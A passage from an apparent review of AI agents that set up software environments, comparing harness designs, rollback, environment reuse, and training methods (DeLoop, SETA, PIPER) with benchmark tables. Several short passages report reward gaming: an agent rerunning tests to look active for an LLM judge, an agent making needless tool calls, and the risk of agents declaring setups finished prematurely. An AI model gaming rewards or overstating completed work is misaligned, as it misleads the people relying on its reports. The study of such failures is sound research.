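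In the DataHub example, the harness would return to the point before the block that installed Node.js 17. It would keep the system packages from the first block and rerun only what came later.

Li and colleagues report a case in which the command-line tool for the database Cassandra failed in the fifth block, and the agent traced the problem to a Python driver from the third block. The harness restored the snapshot taken after the second block, the agent replaced the driver with a fixed version, and the remaining blocks succeeded.

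Across four benchmarks, HerAgent used such long rollbacks in only 20 cases, 14 of which ended in success. Most repairs stayed within the block that failed.

Li and colleagues ran reduced versions of HerAgent on the 54 SetupBench projects to find out which parts of the design matter. Each version used GPT-5.4 and had three attempts per project.

| How the harness runs and repairs the setup | Projects set up |
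|---|---|
| Complete HerAgent | 49 |
| One command at a time, with repairs saved in the script | 42 |
| Blocks, but the model rewrites a failed block from scratch | 40 |
| One command at a time, with rollback after a failure | 29 |
| Eight blocks of fixed size, regardless of their purpose | 26 |
| The whole script at once | 25 |
| Blocks, but without saving repairs in the script | 14 |

The second and fourth rows are the most relevant to rollback. When the harness ran single commands, repairing the live environment and recording the repair worked on 13 more projects than undoing each failure. This suggests that rollback is a poor substitute for a good repair, but it doesn't show that Repo2Run's rollback is harmful, because the fourth row is Li and colleagues' own simplified version of the idea.

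Saving the repairs in the script made the largest difference. Blocks also help, but they take more time and money. The complete system took 21 minutes and cost 31 cents per project, compared with five minutes and 17 cents for single commands with saved repairs.

### Starting from an earlier environment

All the remedies above start with a nearly empty container. *MEnvAgent* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from an environment that has already worked for the same project, if one exists. This is useful for producing training data, when an agent may need to set up dozens of past versions of one project.

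The harness first looks for an environment from the same version. If there is none, it chooses the closest newer one, because newer environments usually support older code. It then runs the tests. If they fail, an agent adds whatever is missing, and if that doesn't work, the harness builds a new environment from scratch.

Guo and colleagues measured the effect on Python projects with ten versions each, using the model Kimi-K2.

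| Version of MEnvAgent | Tasks with passing tests (%) | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Always builds from scratch | 40.5 | 71 |
| Reuses environments without changes | 52.0 | 46 |
| Reuses environments and adds what is missing | 59.0 | 39 |

Reuse clearly saves time. The higher success rate is harder to interpret because the system builds from scratch when reuse fails, which gives the task a second attempt. Reuse itself produced the working environment in 39% of tasks.

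The method also needs earlier environments of the same project. With only one version per project, the results were about the same as building from scratch. It therefore can't help with a project the agent has never seen, though EnvPilot's more general lessons could.

On a larger test with 1,000 tasks in ten languages, MEnvAgent passed 49.0% and took an average of 60 minutes per task. The strongest competing system, SWE-Factory, passed 38.0% and took 104 minutes. Both systems used the same models, but they differ in many ways besides reuse.

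### Remedy, model or extra attempts

Published improvements often combine a new harness with a newer model and several attempts, as in the SetupBench gap between OpenHands with GPT-4.1 and HerAgent with GPT-5.4. Using Li and colleagues' results for each attempt, we can divide this gap roughly into three parts.

| Change | Success rate (%) | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands with GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | |
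| Switch to HerAgent, average of single attempts | 58.6 | 12.3 |
| Switch to GPT-5.4, average of single attempts | 72.8 | 14.2 |
| Count a project if any of three attempts succeeds | 90.7 | 17.9 |

The sizes of the three parts depend somewhat on their order, and the calculation assumes that OpenHands had one attempt per project. Even so, the new harness probably accounts for less than a third of the total. The extra attempts would help a user less than the table suggests, because the benchmark's hidden test determined which of the three environments worked, and a user without such a test might pick the wrong one.

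HerAgent's advantage almost disappears on the Python projects of Repo2Run's own benchmark. With GPT-4o and up to three attempts each, HerAgent set up 366 of 420 projects and Repo2Run set up 361. HerAgent's clearest benefit there was its lower cost, about an eighth of Repo2Run's.

Switching to a better model can also help more than changing the harness. In the EnvPilot study, replacing GPT-4o-mini with DeepSeek-V3-0324 raised the adapted SWE-agent's success rate by 38 percentage points, about three times the gain from adding the memory to DeepSeek. The memory helped GPT-4o-mini more, raising its success rate by 22 points.

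SetupX set up 92 of 100 Python projects with Qwen3.5-Plus. When Zhou and colleagues replaced that model with Claude Opus 4.6, the agent set up the same number at more than ten times the cost. Only eight projects were left to gain, so this test could not have shown a large improvement. It does show that a cheap model in a good harness can set up most of these projects.

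## Can training reduce repetition and improve setup?

A harness can block a repeated command, but in the DeLoop study the model kept proposing it. Three methods relevant to environment setup train the model itself, and all have been applied to Qwen3-8B. DeLoop trains the model to leave loops, SETA rewards it for completing terminal tasks, and PIPER trains it to write setup scripts.

### How DeLoop turns a loop into a training example

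Chen and colleagues, who published DeLoop in October 2026, make training examples from the agent's own runs:

1. They run the agent on training tasks with a compressed history and flag every exact repeat.
2. For each repeat, they look through the rest of the run for the first action that is not itself a repeat and is a different call.
3. They save the history before the repeat together with two possible next actions. The repeat is the rejected action, and the later one is the chosen action.

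A loop produces a pair only if the agent leaves it. The run doesn't have to solve its task, and 82.6% of the 8,000 pairs for Qwen3-8B come from failed runs.

This invented terminal trace gives one pair:

| Step | Command | Output | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `sudo apt install -y nginx` | sudo: command not found | History |
| 2 | `ls /etc/nginx` | No such file or directory | History |
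| 3 | `sudo apt install -y nginx` | sudo: command not found | Rejected action |
| 4 | `id -u` | 0 | Chosen action |
| 5 | `apt install -y nginx` | Installs nginx | None |

This pair trains the model to check which user it is running as after steps 1 and 2, instead of trying the installation again. The pair doesn't include the command at step 5 that solved the problem.

If the agent had tried `sudo apt-get install -y nginx` at step 4, the rule would have made that useless command the chosen action, because its wording is new. Training could then replace exact repeats with near-repeats. This didn't happen on CodeGym, where near-duplicate calls fell from 34.3% to 19.0% of Qwen3-8B's actions. Commands such as `source` print nothing and sometimes have to be repeated, but the rule would treat the repeats as mistakes.

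The training method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. It minimises this loss:

L = −log σ( β log [π_θ(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log [π_θ(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)] )

- x is the history before the repeat.
- y⁺ is the chosen action and y⁻ the rejected one.
- π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to action y after history x.
- π_ref(y|x) is the same probability in a frozen copy of the original model.
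- β sets how much a change in these probabilities counts. Here it is 0.05.
- σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

At the start, the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the chosen action gains probability relative to the rejected one.

Training does not necessarily make the chosen actions more likely in absolute terms. In one logged run, the model mainly learned to avoid the rejected actions, whose average log-probability fell from −40.6 to −132.6. The average for the chosen actions also fell slightly, from −44.0 to −51.1.

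### Results by model

Chen and colleagues trained five models on pairs from their own runs and tested them on 300 new CodeGym tasks with compressed histories.

| Model | Runs with a loop (%) | Tasks solved (%) | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3 → 6.1 | 25.1 → 25.9 | 15.0 → 4.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.7 → 2.0 | 17.8 → 19.4 | 17.5 → 5.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.7 → 26.0 | 49.7 → 55.3 | 19.2 → 15.0 |
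| Qwen3-14B | 42.9 → 12.3 | 45.1 → 52.3 | 15.3 → 8.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5 → 12.9 | 37.7 → 44.8 | 13.5 → 8.8 |

After training, loops became much less common in all five models, but only three solved clearly more tasks. Runs shortened the least in those three. In the other two, runs shrank to about a third of their former length, and the models solved about as many tasks as before. Five models are too few to establish that success improves less when runs shorten more, but that pattern would fit what the trained Qwen3-8B does when it avoids a loop, as described below.

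For Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, much of the gain from training makes up for losses caused by summarising the history. Summarising had lowered each model's success rate by about nine percentage points, and training recovered about seven.

The result closest to environment setup is on Terminal-Bench, where training only on CodeGym pairs cut Qwen3-8B's unproductive duplicate calls from 16.6 to 6.9 per task. Chen and colleagues don't give a success rate for this test, so it's unclear whether the model also finished more tasks.

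They also trained a variant, DeLoop-Mix, with 4,635 additional pairs from other environments, including Terminal-Bench. In AppWorld, its loop rate was 40.9%, down from 73.7% for the untrained model, but success also fell, from 7.0% to 5.8%. In the science simulation ScienceWorld, the loop rate fell from 96.5% to 83.5% and success from 3.5% to 1.5%. The untrained model solved so few of these tasks that the drops in success may be due to chance, but even the large reduction in AppWorld loops brought no visible gain in success.

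### Why fewer loops need not mean more finished tasks

Other versions of the training show how loosely the two measures are connected. All the figures are for Qwen3-8B on CodeGym.

| Training | Runs with a loop (%) | Tasks solved (%) | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3 | 25.1 | 15.0 |
| Imitating the chosen actions only | 37.7 | 21.3 | Not given |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty for each repeat | 15.0 | 24.7 | 6.4 |
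| DeLoop | 6.1 | 25.9 | 4.7 |
| DeLoop with a higher learning rate | 0.7 | 19.3 | 1.6 |
| DeLoop-Mix | 10.1 | 30.3 | 5.9 |
| Pairs from other environments only | 55.3 | 31.3 | 15.1 |

Imitating the chosen actions reduces loops much less than DeLoop does, because it gives the model no examples of what to avoid. The version with the fewest loops solves fewer tasks than the untrained model because it usually stops after one or two steps. The last version solves the most tasks, although it loops almost as often as before.

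An agent can avoid a loop by finding a better action or by giving up. To test which of these training encourages, Chen and colleagues stopped runs at 250 points where the untrained model had looped and noted each model's next action. DeLoop training reduced the share of repeats from 15.6% to 6.0%. The trained model took the recorded way out of the loop in roughly a fifth of cases, about as often as before, but it ended the task by submitting an answer in 24.0% of cases, up from 3.6%.

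They also prove a limit on what avoiding repeats can achieve by itself. Suppose every action after compression has at least a 10% chance of being a repeat, because the agent can't tell from its summary what it has already done. To average no more than 0.2 repeats per task, the agent can take at most two actions after compression on average. It can take more without exceeding that repeat limit only if it gets better at recognising repeats.

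DeLoop reduced repetition to some extent. In steps six to ten, among runs that got that far, repeats fell from 22.3% of actions before training to 4.1% after, so shorter runs don't explain the whole reduction. Stopping early also did no measurable harm on CodeGym. On the 164 tasks where the trained model answered within four steps on average, both models solved 30.1%, but the trained model took 2.7 steps and the untrained model took 13.

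Stopping early is more likely to cause failure in environment setup than in CodeGym. A CodeGym answer can be a single number, which an agent may get right without finishing the work, but a package the agent never installed stays missing. An agent that learned to declare a setup finished whenever it was about to repeat itself would score well on measures of repetition but leave more environments unfinished.

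### Rewards that discourage or cause repetition

A penalty for repetition may help more when the model is also rewarded for success. In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on simulated household tasks. They rewarded it for completing the task and gave it a small penalty whenever an observation repeated within a run. After 100 training steps, 37.0% of its observations were duplicates, compared with 59.3% for a model trained without the penalty, and it completed considerably more tasks. It also explored more, finding the object it needed in 87.5% of runs, compared with 76.6% for the other model.

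Their rule compares only the observations, so it would penalise the near-repeat in the `sudo` case, where two different commands returned the same error. But it would also penalise every command that prints nothing after the first such command, such as `cd` or `export`, because their outputs are all empty. Dupty and colleagues note that exact matching suits environments with fixed wording, which a terminal doesn't have.

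Badly designed rewards can teach a model to repeat commands. Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4AgenticRL*, trained Qwen3.5-9B to fix bugs, partly by having a language model judge whether the agent had completed each stage of its work. The agent could satisfy the judge by appearing active, for instance by rerunning a test when a stage called for several attempts at a fix. Without a penalty for this, repeated commands rose 66.8% above the untrained model's level. With the penalty, they almost disappeared, and success on SWE-bench Verified was 56.0% instead of 49.4%.

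*One Policy Is Enough* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a chemistry agent was rewarded for making all the tool calls a question needed but not penalized for extra ones. The agent learned to make 18 calls where about three were enough. Half of the calls repeated a tool it had already used, and in 97% of runs it reached the call limit without answering.

### SETA's terminal tasks

SETA, from July 2026, rewards an agent for the result, however the agent reaches it. Shen and colleagues built 4,567 terminal tasks, most based on questions from sites such as Stack Overflow, code notebooks and collections of shell commands. Each task has a container, instructions, a reference solution and a set of tests. Before accepting a task, they checked that every test failed when the agent did nothing and passed after the reference solution was run.

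Training used only 560 of these tasks because computing power was limited. The method, GRPO, has the model attempt each task 16 times and compares the rewards. It makes the actions from above-average attempts more likely and those from below-average attempts less likely. If all 16 attempts earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from the task.

For this reason, the reward gives credit for partial success:

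r = tests passed / total tests + 0.2 if all tests pass

With partial credit, an attempt that passes seven of eight tests earns a reward of 0.875, and one that passes all eight earns 1.2. An all-or-nothing reward would give the first attempt zero, the same as an attempt that did nothing. Partial credit raised the share of tasks with useful differences between attempts from 49% to 86%.

| Model and test | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
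|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Terminal-Bench 1.0 | 7.8 | 17.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 3.1 | 10.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 40 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Terminal-Bench 2.0, any of five attempts | 54 | 58 |

The Qwen3-8B figures are averages of eight runs, and the model's best run on Terminal-Bench 2.0 after training reached 12%. The gain is clear, but the trained model is still weak. Wang and colleagues report that Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model of similar size, scores 19.3% on the same benchmark without SETA's training, though in a different harness. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the three-point gain is about as large as the reported uncertainty of 2.5 points.

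The result most relevant to setup comes from CompileBench, where an agent compiles real software and repairs build errors. With four attempts per task, Qwen3-8B solved one of 15 tasks before training and six afterwards.

In the nginx task, both models found `sudo` and `systemctl` missing, but only the trained model changed its approach after the first error. This is one example, and Shen and colleagues don't count repeated commands for either model, so it doesn't show that training reduced repetition in general. The higher scores don't show this either, since a model can solve more tasks by knowing more commands or writing better configuration files.

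### PIPER's setup scripts

In *PIPER*, Kovrigin, Eliseeva and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B for environment setup. The model reads a project's documentation and configuration files, then writes one Bash script. It gets no feedback and can't try again, so the results can show whether training improves setup, but not whether it reduces loops. The prompt states that the script will run as root and must not use `sudo`.

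To find out what the model needed to learn, Kovrigin and colleagues read 40 scripts that GPT-4o had written for EnvBench projects. Two worked, 16 ended with an error, and 22 left imports unresolved. The most common problem, in ten projects, was a package that the code used but no configuration file listed. In nine, the script left out optional dependencies that developers need, such as test packages.

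Two of the 40 scripts installed packages for one version of Python but didn't make the system use that version. This resembles a lost version switch, except that these scripts never made the switch properly.

Training had two stages. In the first, Qwen3-8B imitated 2,500 scripts by the larger Qwen3-32B, all of which had ended with exit code zero. The second was reinforcement learning with this reward:

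- −1 if the answer contains no script
- 0 if the script ends with a nonzero exit code
- otherwise 1 − n/100, where n is the number of unresolved imports, with a minimum of 0

During this second stage, GPT-4.1 reads each script and predicts its exit code and number of missing imports, so no script is run. This avoids starting a separate container for every attempt, but the model being trained learns from predictions that may be wrong. The reward is also more lenient than EnvBench's scoring. A script that leaves one import unresolved earns 0.99, while EnvBench counts it as a failure.

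| Model | EnvBench, average per run (of 329) | Repo2Run's projects, any of five attempts (of 420) | Terminal-Bench, any of ten attempts (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2.6 | 32 | 8 |
| After imitation only | 13.0 | 98 | 2 |
| After reinforcement learning only | 11.8 | 77 | 9 |
| After both (PIPER) | 19 | 103 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 19 | 67 | 25 |
| GPT-5 | 25 | 106 | 45 |

PIPER matched the much larger GPT-4o on EnvBench and came close to GPT-5 on Repo2Run's projects. Because 228 of the EnvBench projects were also in the training data, the 96 that Kovrigin and colleagues held back from training are a fairer test. On those 96, training raised the average number of projects set up per run from 0.2 to 5.2.

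On Terminal-Bench, where the agent works step by step, PIPER solved fewer tasks than the untrained model. The numbers are small, but imitation seems to have caused the drop, perhaps because the model had practised only complete scripts. In the SETA study, by contrast, Qwen3-8B improved after imitating 1,112 successful step-by-step runs by Kimi-K2.5. The share of Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks it solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 2.25% to 15.7%.

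### Does any reward test whether changes last?

DeLoop takes no account of the finished environment, so it can't train an agent to make changes last. SETA's reward only partly covers this. Its tests run from a separate script, which normally wouldn't have access to a variable the agent had exported in its own shell. But the tests may check only goals stated in the instructions. In the nginx task, for example, a server that would be gone after a restart passed every test.

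PIPER's judge, GPT-4.1, has to predict the state of a new container after a script runs, which is closer to what the reward should measure. Choosing the wrong Python version should lower the reward, but only if GPT-4.1 detects the mistake.

*DockSmith* comes closest to testing for lasting changes, though in its evaluation rather than its training. The model learns from records of agents building Docker images, and its developers test it on Multi-Docker-Eval, where the Dockerfile has to build and the project has to run. A setting that the model doesn't write into the Dockerfile therefore can't help it pass.

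Training could do the same by running SETA's tests in a fresh shell, or in an image rebuilt from the agent's commands, and basing the reward only on those results. A fresh shell would add little time, but rebuilding an image for each of 16 attempts could take longer than the attempts themselves. GRPO would also need tasks where some attempts keep the change and others lose it, because the model learns only from differences in reward between attempts.
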